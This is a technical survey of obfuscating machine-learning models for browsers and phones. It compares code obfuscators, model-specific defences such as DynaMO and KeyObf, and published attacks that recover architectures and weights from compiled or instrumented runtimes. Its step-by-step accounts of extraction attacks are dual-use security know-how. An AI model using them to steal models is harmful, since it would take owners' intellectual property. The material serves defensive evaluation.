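Wang, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging WebAssembly for Numerical JavaScript Code Virtualization*, used an interpreter in WebAssembly to hide numerical JavaScript code. Their tool, JSPro, breaks a line like q = a + b into small steps (load a, load b, add, store) and encodes them as bytes for the interpreter to run. Code that deals with the page stays in JavaScript and exchanges numbers with the interpreter through shared memory, where a visitor could read them.

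In tests on ten numerical programs in Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge and on three phones, JSPro on average improved speed by 15.7% across the browsers and 38.2% across the phones, and made the code 28.2% smaller. The baseline for these figures is unclear. In the paper's abstract, the comparison is with other obfuscators, but in the results section it seems to be with the unprotected programs.

A speed gain is plausible on either reading, because WebAssembly runs faster than JavaScript and can offset the slowdown from the interpreter. But a neural network that already runs in WebAssembly cannot gain speed this way. When Zhong and colleagues applied Tigress, another obfuscator that uses virtualisation, to compiled networks on x86, the networks ran 194 to 633 times slower.

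There is little evidence that JSPro resists attack. Wang and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer a protected sample themselves and found it difficult, partly because browsers at the time could not debug WebAssembly. Browsers' developer tools can now debug it.

#### JSProtect

*JSPROTECT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an obfuscator that Tencent built for mini-games, small JavaScript games that run inside its WeChat app. Much of the work went into limiting how much obfuscation enlarges and slows the code. JSProtect analyses where each name in a program can be used, so it can reuse the same short name in many places, and it computes each hidden value once and stores it. The table compares it with JavaScript Obfuscator, the open-source tool behind Obfuscator.IO. The last row gives the share of small test programs whose output GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could predict by reading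 the code.

| Test | Original code | JSProtect | JavaScript Obfuscator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing about 65 MB of text | 7.9 s | 8.1 s | 334.1 s |
| Drawing one frame with a graphics library | 1 ms | 5 ms | 24 ms |
| Memory used by that library | 9 MB | 15 MB | 53 MB |
| Code size of a large game | 20 MB | 23.9 MB | 239.5 MB |
| Outputs that GPT-4o predicted | 94.8% | 1.7% | 66.2% |

On 50 real mini-games, JSProtect reduced the average frame rate from 45 per second to 41 or 35 (the paper gives both figures). None of these programs contained a neural network. In a page that runs a model, the runtime does most of the arithmetic, so obfuscating only the page's script should slow the page only slightly.

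About 10,000 active mini-games use the tool, and Li and colleagues report that plagiarism fell by 91% in the year after they deployed it. This is rare field evidence that obfuscation can reduce copying, but it is a before-and-after figure from the company itself, and other measures against plagiarism may have contributed. Games also suit obfuscation better than models do, because a thief has to find and replace WeChat's own libraries in a mini-game's code before it will run anywhere else, whereas a stolen model can often be run without changes.

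### Why compiled networks are easy to recognise

Zhong and colleagues explain why obfuscators for ordinary software work badly on neural networks. Compilers usually give each operator its own function, which receives the memory addresses of the operator's input, weights and output, so an attacker can study one operator at a time. Each function usually contains nested loops over tensors, and the pattern of loops differs between, for example, a convolution and a pooling layer.

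A single run on random numbers exercises nearly all of a neural network's code, because the network carries out almost the same instructions whatever the input is. Even ReLU's choice between zero and its input compiles to an instruction with no branch. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, so an analyst has to find inputs that reach every part of it.

The arithmetic is hard to disguise too. Obfuscators can replace an addition with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and operations on bits, for example

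x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2 · (x ∧ y)

where ⊕ gives the bits that differ between the two numbers and ∧ gives the bits that both contain. For 5 and 3 this is 6 + 2 · 1 = 8. Such identities hold for integers, but most unquantised networks calculate in floating point. That leaves only the address calculations to disguise, and an attacker can watch the real addresses as the program runs. Quantised models that multiply integers directly would give an obfuscator more to work with, and quantised models are common in browsers.

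### Attacks on compiled networks

LibSteal recovers a model's architecture from TVM's code library alone, without the weights or the file of connections. It starts from the fact that each function checks the size of its data before it calculates anything. In one function from VGG16, an image classifier, the checks show that the input has 64 channels of 32 × 32 numbers and the output has 64 channels of 16 × 16. Few operators fit. For a convolution or pooling layer with the usual settings, the output width is

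(W + 2P − K) / S + 1

where W is the input width, P the padding on each side, K the width of the sliding window and S the size of its steps. A window of 2 moving in steps of 2 without padding gives (32 − 2) / 2 + 1 = 16.

LibSteal generates and compiles the candidate layers that fit, then compares their loops with those of the unknown function. In one case, max pooling scored 0.94 for similarity, average pooling 0.52 and convolution 0.27, so the layer was max pooling. LibSteal then looks for an order in which each layer's output size matches the next layer's input size.

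Zhang and colleagues recovered 10 of the 11 layers in a digit classifier, missing only a dropout layer, which does nothing after training. In three larger classifiers, they recovered 63% to 73% of the layers. They then trained the recovered architectures from scratch with the original settings. The digit classifier came within 0.13 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the larger classifiers fell short by 2.6 to 8.2 points.

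Many of the missing layers were repeats. When several layers are identical, the library contains their function only once, and the code alone doesn't show how often the model uses it. A visitor to a web page could find out by counting the calls while the model runs. The visitor would normally also have the weights and wouldn't need to retrain anything.

Two other tools, DnD and BTD, recover the weights along with the architecture. DnD is a static attack that analyses the code without running it, while BTD is a dynamic attack that records what the program does as it runs. Like LibSteal, both work on native programs. WebAssembly has a different instruction set, so an attacker would have to adapt all three tools, but the code would have the same loops and lack of branches.

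### General obfuscation against these attacks

Zhong and colleagues extended BTD and tried it on networks that they had protected with four general obfuscators. The attack runs each function on random numbers and records which memory it reads and writes, which reveals the output array. It runs the function again and logs every instruction until the first number in the output is finished. Then it works backwards from that number and discards every instruction that did not contribute to it. For a small convolution, what remains is equivalent to

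out[0] = in[0]·w[0] + in[1]·w[1] + in[3]·w[2] + in[4]·w[3]

In an image three pixels wide, inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4 form the 2 × 2 square in the top left corner, so the operator is a convolution with a 2 × 2 filter. Flattening and virtualisation mostly add instructions that control which code runs next, and working backwards removes these instructions.

The researchers used six networks, three for images and three for text or similar sequences. They counted a function as recovered if the attack found both the operator's type and its settings, such as the filter size. They ran DnD only on the image networks.

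| Obfuscator | Main techniques | Run time compared with original | Recovered by DnD | Recovered by extended BTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusor | Fake branches | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 82 of 82 | 546 of 546 |
| O-LLVM | Flattening, fake branches, disguised arithmetic | 1.8 to 7.1 times | 0 of 82 | 546 of 546 |
| Tigress | Virtualisation, fake branches | 194 to 633 times | 0 of 82 | 522 of 546 |
| Loki | Virtualisation, disguised arithmetic | Over 1,700 times | 0 of 82 | 10 of 10 |

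Overall, the dynamic attack recovered 98.5% of the functions. The 24 failures under Tigress happened because the instruction log exceeded the researchers' one-terabyte limit. Loki has only ten functions in the last column because four of the six networks ran out of memory under it before finishing a prediction.

Three of the obfuscators completely stopped DnD, the static attack, so testing with it alone would have made them look excellent. They also slowed the dynamic attack. For the three image networks, that attack took 38 minutes without protection, almost 11 hours with O-LLVM and 6.7 days with Tigress. But the attack is automated and the attacker has to wait only once, whereas the owner's users would wait hundreds of times longer for every prediction.

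### Obfuscators designed for neural networks

#### FlatD

With ordinary flattening, if a block ends by setting the dispatcher's number to 1 or 5, a reader can look up both values in the dispatcher's table and see which blocks may follow. *FlatD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, prevents this. The obfuscated program computes a secret value when a function starts, combines it with the dispatcher's number and passes the result through a one-way hash function. It uses the hash to find the next block's address in an encoded table and jumps there. *FlatD* also copies the dispatcher into every block, which removes the central loop.

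The BTD attack correctly named 38% to 65% of operators in programs protected by FlatD, compared with 91% to 97% under O-LLVM's ordinary flattening. The LibSteal attack correctly named 25% in a digit classifier and 9% in VGG16 under FlatD, compared with 58% and 41% under O-LLVM. These tests are small. The digit classifier has only 12 operators, so one more correct answer can raise the result by about 8 percentage points.

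Programs protected with FlatD took 134% to 280% of the original running time, which was close to O-LLVM's result for most models. They gave the same predictions as the originals on all the sampled pictures. O-LLVM broke one model, MobileNet, and none of its predictions matched the original's.

FlatD might do worse against Zhong and colleagues' extended version of BTD, which they did not test on it. The original BTD scored 91% to 97% on O-LLVM's flattening, and the extended version recovered everything that O-LLVM protected. FlatD could be vulnerable because it doesn't change the operators' arithmetic, and because someone who records a running program can see which block follows which without solving the hash.

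A browser version of FlatD would have to give up some of its concealment, because FlatD relies on jumps to computed addresses and WebAssembly doesn't allow these. WebAssembly code can branch only to enclosing blocks or through a table of listed targets.

#### NeuroShield

Zhong and colleagues then built their own obfuscator, NeuroShield, which obscures the features that make networks recognisable. It combines several operators into one function so that an attacker can no longer study them separately. It also reorders loops so that no output number is finished until late in the run, which makes the attacker's log much longer.

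Its most original technique is to add fake operators. Suppose that one number in a layer's output always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data. NeuroShield inserts a check that runs the real next operator if the number is in that range, and otherwise runs a fake one, perhaps a convolution with made-up settings. Real inputs almost always lead to the real operator, but random inputs often don't, so an attacker who uses random inputs ends up analysing the fake one. One function can contain up to 27 paths. The researchers ran angr, a tool that tries to work out which inputs lead down each path, on four protected networks for five days, and it fully resolved 1 of 34 functions.

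The extended BTD attack recovered 1 of 33 functions (3%) in the image networks protected by NeuroShield and 201 of 426 (47%) in the other protected networks. NeuroShield protected the second group less well because their layers connect in more complicated ways, which makes the layers harder to combine. The protected networks ran 7.8% to 36.1% slower, and their code grew to up to three times its original size.

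The fake operators can also reduce accuracy, since an unusual but genuine input may fall outside the expected range. Five of the six networks lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on test data. The sixth, a protein model with a small training set, lost 3.35 points. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about half to prevent such losses.

These results are much better than those of the general obfuscators, but they depend on the attacker not having realistic inputs. Zhong and colleagues accept that a valid input would trigger the real path, but argue that attackers rarely have one because the user's side often prepares the data before sending it to the model. On a web page, though, the visitor has the code that prepares the data. They can hold an ordinary photo up to the camera and record what the model does with it.

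That would leave the combined functions as the main obstacle. When the researchers used this technique alone, the attack recovered 12% of functions in the image networks and 62% in the others, so some protection might remain in a browser, particularly for image models. NeuroShield makes most of its changes before the compiler produces machine code, and it uses LLVM, a compiler toolkit that can also produce WebAssembly. It should be easier to move to the web than FlatD, although Zhong and colleagues tested it only on a server.

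### Reversing obfuscation automatically

Rule-based tools for undoing JavaScript obfuscation look for the patterns that a particular obfuscator produces. They are fast but fragile. Language models are more flexible, but they make mistakes.

Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) compared the two in *JSDEOBSBENCH*. They applied seven kinds of obfuscation, alone and in combination, to 1,298 short JavaScript programs, each a solution to a different coding problem. The seven included renaming, string encoding and flattening, but not virtualisation. They asked six language models to restore the code, then ran the restored programs in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, to see whether they still solved the original problems.

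GPT-4o's versions passed 93% of the time, and those of Codestral, a model specialised in code, passed 84% of the time. The other four models' versions passed between 30% and 64% of the time. Two rule-based tools also passed about 84% of the time, but a program can pass this test without becoming any easier to read. One of those tools reduced the code's complexity by only 2% on average and the other by 22%, while GPT-4o reduced it by 38%. String encoding was the hardest technique for the language models to undo.

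These results do not necessarily conflict with the 1.7% that GPT-4o scored on programs protected by JSProtect, because the tasks and obfuscators were different. Li and colleagues asked the models to predict a program's output, which requires getting every step of the calculation right. An attacker does not need to predict the output, because they can run the program.

Google uses CASCADE, which combines a language model with conventional tools, to find malicious JavaScript. It undoes the string encoding of Obfuscator.IO in two stages (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2026, *CASCADE*). Google's Gemini model finds the three helper functions that store, shuffle and look up the hidden text. A compiler then runs those functions in a sandbox and replaces each lookup with the text it returns. The language model never rewrites the code itself, so it can't introduce errors into it. A stronger Gemini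 model made such an error when the researchers asked it to restore a program that prints "world hello" and it returned "hello world".

CASCADE uses Gemini and a compiler stage to undo obfuscation. In tests on 11,740 obfuscated files, Gemini returned an answer for 99.3%, and 99.56% of those answers were correct. The compiler stage restored an average of 945 pieces of text per file in 2.3 seconds. Its 98.93% success rate counts files it finished within a minute without crashing, and nobody checked that all the restored text was correct. CASCADE doesn't yet undo control-flow flattening.

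This is a serious weakness for a site that hides its model-loading code with Obfuscator.IO's string encoding, because the restored text would include the names of the runtime's functions and probably the address of the model file. Google ran these tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, at a cost low enough to scan millions of files a day.

The models tested in JsDeObsBench date from 2024 or earlier, and those available in late 2026 are far better at programming. They can also work as agents that run code, check the result and try again. Chen and colleagues found that the most common failure was restored code that no longer worked. An agent can catch many such errors by running the original and restored programs on the same inputs. Jiang and colleagues plan to turn CASCADE into an agent that chooses which of the compiler's transformations to apply, so it could handle other obfuscators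 without new rules for each one.

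## Tests of obfuscating the model itself

Running a JavaScript obfuscator on a website leaves the site's AI model unchanged. *Your machine learning model is not obfuscated*, a warning from JavaScript Obfuscator, a company that sells such a tool, explains that the tool's plugins select only the JavaScript files when a developer builds the site. The developer needs a separate method, called model obfuscation, to disguise the model's weights or graph.

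Nobody appears to have obfuscated an AI model, compiled it to WebAssembly, run it in a browser and measured how well it resists attack. Vandenberghe (2026) came closest in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, which compiles whole models to WebAssembly to protect them from theft. But the protection comes from Arm TrustZone, an isolated part of a device's processor that web pages can't use. The models run there, and only a program inside it can decrypt them.

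Most existing experiments used TFLite models on phones and workstations. They usually measured whether an attacker could recover the owner's original weights, but many thieves only need a working copy.

### ModelObfuscator

TFLite is open source and accepts custom operators. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, used both facts to build a tool that rewrites a model file and its runtime together, in five steps:

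1. **Renaming.** Each layer gets its own random name, such as "Tozwyu", even if several layers do the same thing. The tool copies the operator's source code under each new name.
2. **Moving the weights.** The tool takes the weights out of the model file and writes them into the source code of the renamed operators.
3. **Hiding the structure.** The model file gives false output sizes for the layers, which the modified runtime ignores.
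4. **Adding shortcuts.** The file lists connections between layers that the runtime never uses.
5. **Adding layers.** Dummy layers produce data that has no effect on the answer.

The tool then recompiles the runtime, which becomes the only one that can run the new file.

The researchers tested ten models, two from Android apps and eight from a public collection. Before obfuscation, three conversion tools could each convert nine or ten of them, and a program that parses the file's binary structure could read all ten. Huang and Chen's attack, which looks for a model's public relative, worked on eight. After all five obfuscation steps, all these attacks failed on every model. Any single step stopped the converters and the parser, but moving the weights was the only step that by itself affected Huang and Chen's attack, reducing its successes from eight to two.

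Stopping a conversion tool is a weak test of obfuscation, because an operator the tool doesn't recognize can be enough, as in Google Meet's model. Zhou and colleagues expect recovering the weights from their compiled runtime to take a lot of manual work, but they didn't measure how much.

The obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. Average time per input rose from 108.8 to 110.2 milliseconds, or about 1%. Average memory use rose by 20%, from 62.2 to 74.8 MB. The increase was 60% for the fruit-recognition model but only 7% for MiDaS, a much larger model that estimates depth in pictures.

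Obfuscation also increased storage. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the runtime grew by more than that saving, so the total rose by between 3.2 MB (fruit recognition) and 59.8 MB (MiDaS). These increases were between 58% and 121% of the size of the original model files. A website would have to send the extra data to every new visitor, whereas a phone user downloads it once with the app.

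A thief who only wants to run the model can take the new file and the new runtime together, because they form a complete program with an ordinary interface. The five steps make it harder to retrain the model, move it to another framework or calculate gradients. However, anyone who extracts the weights from the runtime gets the owner's originals, because none of the steps changes their values.

### Replacing the model file with code

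ModelObfuscator leaves a .tflite file on the device, so an attacker can still find the model. In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) removed the file with a tool called CustomDLCoder. The tool reads a model and copies from TFLite's source code only the functions that model needs on a particular processor. It then fills in the weights and settings and joins the pieces into one C++ program. Some settings depend on the device and don't appear in the model file, so the tool tries plausible combinations until the program's outputs match the original model's on 100 random inputs.

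The researchers used CustomDLCoder to convert 11 models, including GPT-2, an early language model, into programs that reproduced the original outputs exactly. The conversion also improved performance, which is rare for a protection. The programs ran faster because they skip reading a graph and choosing functions for it. On a workstation, average time per input fell by 21.8% and memory use by 68.8%. On a Xiaomi phone, time fell by 24.3% and memory use by 36.0%.

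CustomDLCoder's security results are less impressive than they look. A keyword search found all 11 original models and all 11 versions protected by ModelObfuscator, but none of CustomDLCoder's programs. The other attacks also failed or didn't apply, because they rely on a model file and its programs don't have one.

An attacker who analyses compiled code doesn't need a model file. In a simplified listing of CustomDLCoder's source, a convolution is one function call with the input, weights and output as separate arguments. Zhong and colleagues say this pattern makes compiled networks easy to recognise. Tsiatsikas and colleagues' tool REDLC turns programs from the TVM compiler back into Keras models. It recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy, and adversarial examples based on the recovered models reduced the target models' accuracy by 88.65% on average. REDLC would need changes to work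 on CustomDLCoder's programs, and nobody seems to have published an attempt. CustomDLCoder's developers propose obfuscating the generated code as well, but the experiments on compiled networks suggest that general code obfuscators would add little protection against someone who can run the program.

As with ModelObfuscator, a thief who wants only the answers can copy the whole program.

### Recording the weights while the model runs

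*DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that broke ModelObfuscator, an earlier tool from largely the same team. The attack tool, DLModelExplorer, uses instrumentation, the insertion of extra instructions into a program as it runs.

The tool starts from the random operator names. The runtime uses each name to find the matching code, so the attacker can do the same. Every operator prepares its weights in the same way, and TFLite's source code is public, so the tool can find where to insert an instruction that saves the weights to a file.

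To find the dummy layers, the tool makes one operator at a time copy its input to its output. If the model's result stays the same, that operator was a dummy. The tool then identifies the real operators that have weights by comparing the sizes of the input, weights and output. For the rest, it feeds the recorded input to known operators until one gives the recorded output.

The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. On the same ten models, it recovered 98.76% of the weights, distinguished real operators from dummies 99.89% of the time and correctly named 98.39% of the operators. Like encryption, ModelObfuscator fails against this attack because the runtime still needs the correct weights.

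### Weight changes that cancel out

The team's new defence, DynaMO, avoids ever restoring the original weights. It uses the kind of rescaling described earlier, in which a change to one layer's weights cancels out in a later layer. Take two layers:

h = W1·x + b1

y = W2·h + b2

DynaMO picks a number a and replaces W1 with a·W1, b1 with a·b1 and W2 with W2/a. The last bias, b2, stays the same. The layers now compute

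h′ = a·W1·x + a·b1 = a·h

y′ = (W2/a)·(a·h) + b2 = y

Suppose x = 3, W1 = 2, b1 = 1, W2 = 5 and b2 = 4. The original layers give h = 7 and y = 39. With a = 0.5, the stored numbers become W1 = 1, b1 = 0.5, W2 = 10 and b2 = 4. The first layer now gives 3.5, and the second still gives 10 × 3.5 + 4 = 39. Someone who records the first layer sees a weight of 1 instead of 2, and no later step turns it back into 2.

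Many models built for phones apply ReLU6 between layers, which turns negative numbers into 0 and anything above 6 into 6. A scaled number may fall on the wrong side of the upper limit, so DynaMO inserts an extra layer that divides by the scaling factor a and applies ReLU6 again. With a = 0.5, a value of 8 becomes 4, passes through the first ReLU6 unchanged, returns to 8 and ends up as 6, just as in the original model. This works only if a is between 0 and 1. With a = 2, a value of 4 would become 8, drop to 6 at the first ReLU6 and come back as 3 instead of 4.

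The model now needs the extra layers, so DLModelExplorer can't detect them by bypassing them. It recognised only 0.5% of them as additions. The share of weights it extracted fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, and the share of operators it named correctly fell to 57.60%.

Rounding changed the outputs by about one part in seven million on average, and the overhead was small. Compared with the unprotected models, the protected ones took 4.0% longer on a workstation and 1.2% longer on a phone, and they used 28% more memory. The researchers measured speed with 20 extra layers per model but allowed up to 30 in the security test, so the version tested for security may have slightly more overhead.

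#### What the extraction rate measures

The test counts a layer's weights as extracted only if they match the originals to within 0.0001, so the figure of 52.52% does not necessarily mean that the attacker lost nearly half of the model. In the two-layer example, an attacker who records 1, 0.5, 10 and 4 has failed to extract W1, b1 and W2 by this standard, but those four numbers are a complete model that gives the right answer for every input.

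The same is true of the extra layers. If DLModelExplorer wrongly classes one as genuine, a thief who keeps that layer still gets correct results, because the model depends on it. The attack may even have identified most of the original operators. For three of the ten models, the share of operators it named correctly equals the share that belonged to the original model, which is what would happen if it named all the original operators and none of the added ones. This was not the case for PoseNet, where original operators made up 58% of the total and the attack named only 26% correctly.

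The experiment did not measure whether the attacker's rebuilt model gives the right answers. If it does, the attacker can also use it to calculate adversarial examples, because its gradient is the same as the original model's. In the example, raising x by 1 raises y by 5 × 2 = 10 in the original and by 10 × 1 = 10 in the disguised version.

DynaMO therefore protects the original values of the weights, which matter mainly to someone who wants to compare the model with another one.

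### A second test, and a secret key

In November 2026, *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues) retested both tools and tested a new one, KeyObf, using six small-image classifiers and the same instrumentation attack. The table compares these results with those the tools' developers reported.

| Tool | Weights extracted, developers' test | Weights extracted, 2026 test | Slowdown, developers' test | Slowdown, 2026 test |
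|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | 98.76% | 97.76% | 1.3% | 61% |
| DynaMO | 52.52% | 51.60% | 4.0% | 86% |
| KeyObf | – | 48.90% | – | 88% |

The two tests had similar results for extraction but very different results for speed. The choice of models may explain some of the gap. In Song and colleagues' test of four versions of ResNet, KeyObf added more time to those with more layers, from 125 milliseconds for ResNet20 to 339 for ResNet56. But it added only 66 milliseconds to MobileNetV2, which also has many layers. The two tests also used different computers and builds of the runtime. Song and colleagues' own tool was the slowest, so they had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. A developer shouldn't assume a 1% slowdown without measuring it.

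KeyObf adds a secret key to DynaMO's method. To undo the scaling, a later layer has to multiply by 1/a. KeyObf splits this number into two factors:

1/a = r_stored × r_key

If a = 0.2, the layer has to multiply by 5. The model might contain r_stored = 0.25 and the user's encrypted credential might supply r_key = 20, which gives 0.25 × 20 = 5. Someone who copies the files but has no credential gets wrong answers, even after removing the code that checks for a credential. KeyObf is the only one of these tools that tries to stop a thief from getting a working copy.

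The researchers also tried to guess the missing factors for ResNet56, which normally classifies 72.61% of pictures correctly. They assumed that the attacker knew the number and range of the factors and had 100 labelled pictures. They ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it restored 90% of the normal accuracy.

With one factor for the whole model, a systematic search succeeded every time after 53 attempts. With ten factors, a smarter search with 2,000 attempts also succeeded every time. With 22 factors, the smarter search succeeded once. With 44, it never succeeded, although the recovered models still averaged 52.6% accuracy. With 88 or more, accuracy never rose above 10.3%. An owner who uses KeyObf should therefore give each channel of a layer its own factor, which makes 352 for this model.

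That result may not hold against a stronger attacker. The search used only a measure of how good each guess was. Someone who has rebuilt the network could treat the 352 factors as ordinary weights and train them with gradients, which show how to adjust all of them at once. The factors also don't have to be exact. In the more sensitive of two designs, the model still passed the 90% mark when every factor was about 3% too high or almost 5% too low.

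The main difficulty on a website is that visitors need the key to use the model. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users won't share their keys. On a public page everyone is authorised, and the runtime has to decrypt the factors on the visitor's machine, where the visitor can record them. KeyObf might suit a subscription site, since the files would be of little use to non-subscribers until a subscriber published the factors.

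### Recognising disguised weights

DynaMO's scaling is supposed to make it hard to match an adapted model with the public model it came from, but research on a related problem suggests that scaling does little to hide the connection.

In that research, a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as TrustZone, shares the work with an ordinary graphics processor. The graphics processor multiplies by disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the results using a secret that never leaves it. The disguises include scaling the weights, as in DynaMO, and shuffling their order.

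*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on one such system, ShadowNet, which shuffled a layer's filters and added random masks to them. The attacker removes the masks, then puts each filter back in its place by finding the most similar filter in the public model.

*Game of Arrows* identifies a weakness in many of the later schemes. A column of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow, and scaling changes only the length. Suppose a column in the public model is (3, 4) and further training moved it to (3.1, 3.9). Multiplying by 0.5 gives (1.55, 1.95), which still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). An attacker can therefore use the directions to match the obfuscated columns to the public ones, even if they have been scaled and reordered.

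The ArrowCloak defence disguises a model's weights by adding a different multiple of one secret direction to each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) presented an attack that breaks it. Because all the columns share this direction, the attacker can estimate it, remove it from both the public and the disguised weights, and match what is left. The attack needs no queries to the model.

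A month later, a separate team, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the problem is more general. They found that several leading schemes are combinations of four operations: shuffling, scaling and two kinds of mask. Their attack, Collapse, works against any combination of the four. It aims to produce a model that performs about as well as the owner's, not to recover every weight exactly. It needs the public model, the disguised weights and a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data.

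The team also designed two operations that mix the columns and rows with one another. On four models, including two small language models, these operations reduced the stolen copy's accuracy to roughly what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. The researchers tested the operations only against Collapse in its existing form and don't claim that they resist every attack.

These attacks succeeded even though the secret stayed in protected hardware. A web page can't keep such a secret from the visitor. If a site's model descends from a public one, scaling or shuffling its weights probably won't hide that for long.

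### A different model for each user

ModelObfuscator and DynaMO leave the model's answers unchanged, so an attacker who finds a picture that one copy misclassifies can use it against every copy. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, a tool meant to prevent this by giving each device its own version of the model. VeilNN adds groups of units whose effects cancel out, and splits and merges layers. It also changes the weights slightly, so that the boundaries between classes differ slightly from version to version.

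The researchers created altered pictures using one version of the model and tried them on the others. At the recommended settings, the pictures failed 49.19% of the time on average across five attack methods. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 3% on average, a much bigger drawback than DynaMO's rounding errors. At one of these settings, the attack succeeded 80.03% of the time when the attacker had the original model from which all the versions came, compared with 45.51% when the attacker had a single version.

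VeilNN doesn't stop a thief who wants a working copy, because every version works. It could help when an attacker has to fool a model on someone else's machine, as when a phishing page has to get past the detector in each victim's browser. But one person can visit a website many times under different identities, collect dozens of versions and look for an altered input that fools all of them. The experiments test attackers who have one version or the original, but not attackers who have collected many versions. Sending every visitor a different file would also prevent a content delivery network from storing one copy for everyone.

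### From phones to browsers

The best reason to think these results apply to browsers is that phones and browsers can now use the same runtime and the same .tflite files. Google's *LiteRT.js* describes the browser version as the company's existing native runtime, compiled to WebAssembly. A site could therefore modify the runtime as ModelObfuscator does and compile the result for the browser. CustomDLCoder outputs C++, which developers can also compile to WebAssembly, but the tool would have to select code that isn't specific to phone or desktop processors.

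The algebra applies fully in browsers because it doesn't depend on the device. DynaMO's scaling doesn't require a modified runtime, so a developer could apply it to an ONNX or TensorFlow.js model by changing the stored numbers and adding a few standard layers. The conversion tools should also fail on obfuscated browser models, since they only read files.

Moving the weights into the runtime may hide them less well in a browser, because they could end up in one readable block of the WebAssembly module, though they would no longer be in a file with a known format.

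The instrumentation attack would need a new tool to work in a browser. DLModelExplorer relies on Pin, an Intel program that works on native code, and it identifies each operator by a function name that a finished WebAssembly module may not contain. But the runtime still has to match each random name in the model file to the right function, and an attacker can trace that match. A browser version looks feasible with enough engineering work, though nobody seems to have built one.

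Quantization, which is common in browser models, further weakens DynaMO's obfuscation. With a scale of 0.01, an 8-bit file stores a weight of 0.72 as the integer 72. DynaMO might halve every weight in the layer, turning 0.72 into 0.36. The converter then uses a scale of 0.005, and the stored integer is 72 again. An attacker who compares the integers with those of a quantized public model would see no change in the layers that the developer didn't retrain.

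The speed measurements are the results least likely to carry over to browsers. ModelObfuscator, CustomDLCoder and DynaMO ran only on ordinary processors in their developers' tests, and their custom operators are copies of code written for those processors. Google reports that using the graphics processor or a dedicated AI chip makes demanding browser tasks 5 to 60 times faster. If a disguised operator can't run on that hardware, the page loses this speedup, which would matter far more than a 1% slowdown. To keep the speedup, the developer would have to write a graphics-processor version of each disguised operator.

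Browsers also make a stolen package easier to reuse. A compiled phone runtime works only on the type of processor it was built for, whereas a WebAssembly module runs on almost any device with a modern browser. The owner could make the module check which site it is running on, but a thief can remove the check.

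## Measurements of speed and accuracy in the browser

To keep a model's weights inside a compiled WebAssembly module, a developer has to run the model on the visitor's CPU, because the visitor can record any weights that the page sends to the graphics processor (GPU). The main drawback is losing the GPU's speed advantage, which is large for some models and almost zero for others.

### Why WebAssembly beats JavaScript but not the GPU

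JavaScript programs don't declare the types of their variables, such as number or text, so the browser has to work them out while the program runs. WebAssembly declares every type in advance, which lets the browser translate it into efficient machine code. It also has SIMD instructions, each of which processes 128 bits at once, such as four 32-bit numbers.

In *A Hybrid JavaScript–WebAssembly Framework for Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Web Browsers*, Lee and Jeon (2026) compared JavaScript and WebAssembly on three image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50. WebAssembly was generally faster but used much more memory. They also built a hybrid that switches between the two based on image size and measured performance. On the larger of two image sets, the hybrid was slower than either language alone and used the most memory.

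A GPU has many more cores than a CPU, though each is slower, and it can fetch a lot of data at once. This suits a convolution, which repeats the same small sum at every position in an image, because the sums don't depend on each other and can be done at the same time.

### The 2024 baseline

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomizing Deep Learning Inference in Web Browsers*, timed nine models on 50 PCs and 20 mobile devices. There were three models each for image classification, object detection and grammar checking. They ran the models in Chrome through TensorFlow.js and ONNX Runtime Web, using WebAssembly on the CPU and WebGL on the GPU. They compared the times with those of native programs, which run outside the browser. They left out WebGPU, which was not ready.

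On PCs, the browser took on average 16.9 times as long as native code on the CPU and 30.6 times as long on the GPU. On mobile devices the figures were 15.8 and 7.8. (The abstract gives 4.9 for PC GPUs, but in the body of the paper that number is WebGL's advantage over WebAssembly in ONNX Runtime Web.)

Both PC averages probably overstate the browser's slowdown. The GPU average depends heavily on one result: the image classifier VGG16 took 268.7 times as long in TensorFlow.js as in native code, while the other eleven results average about 9 times. The CPU average doesn't match the paper's tables, whose ratios average about 8. Wang and colleagues also report a CPU slowdown of only 8.8 times for Firefox, although Firefox was slightly slower than Chrome in their tests.

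The table gives the average time per picture, in milliseconds, for two image classifiers in ONNX Runtime and its browser version. A discrete GPU is a separate graphics card, while an integrated one shares a chip with the CPU.

| How the model ran | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly alone | 120.6 | 1,275.3 |
| WebAssembly with four threads | 122.4 | 394.7 |
| WebAssembly with SIMD | 106.5 | 358.1 |
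| WebAssembly with both | 105.5 | 172.3 |
| WebGL, integrated GPU | 33.1 | 183.0 |
| WebGL, discrete GPU | 31.4 | 78.2 |
| Native program, CPU | 2.9 | 23.4 |
| Native program, discrete GPU | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Four threads that each process four numbers at a time could in theory make WebAssembly 16 times as fast, but ResNet50 became only 7.4 times as fast. Threads lose time coordinating with one another and competing with the browser's own work, and operators that mainly move data gain little from extra threads or from processing several numbers at once. MobileNetV2 hardly gained in this runtime, but in TensorFlow.js its running time fell from 235.0 to 89.2 milliseconds, so the speedup also depends on the runtime's design.

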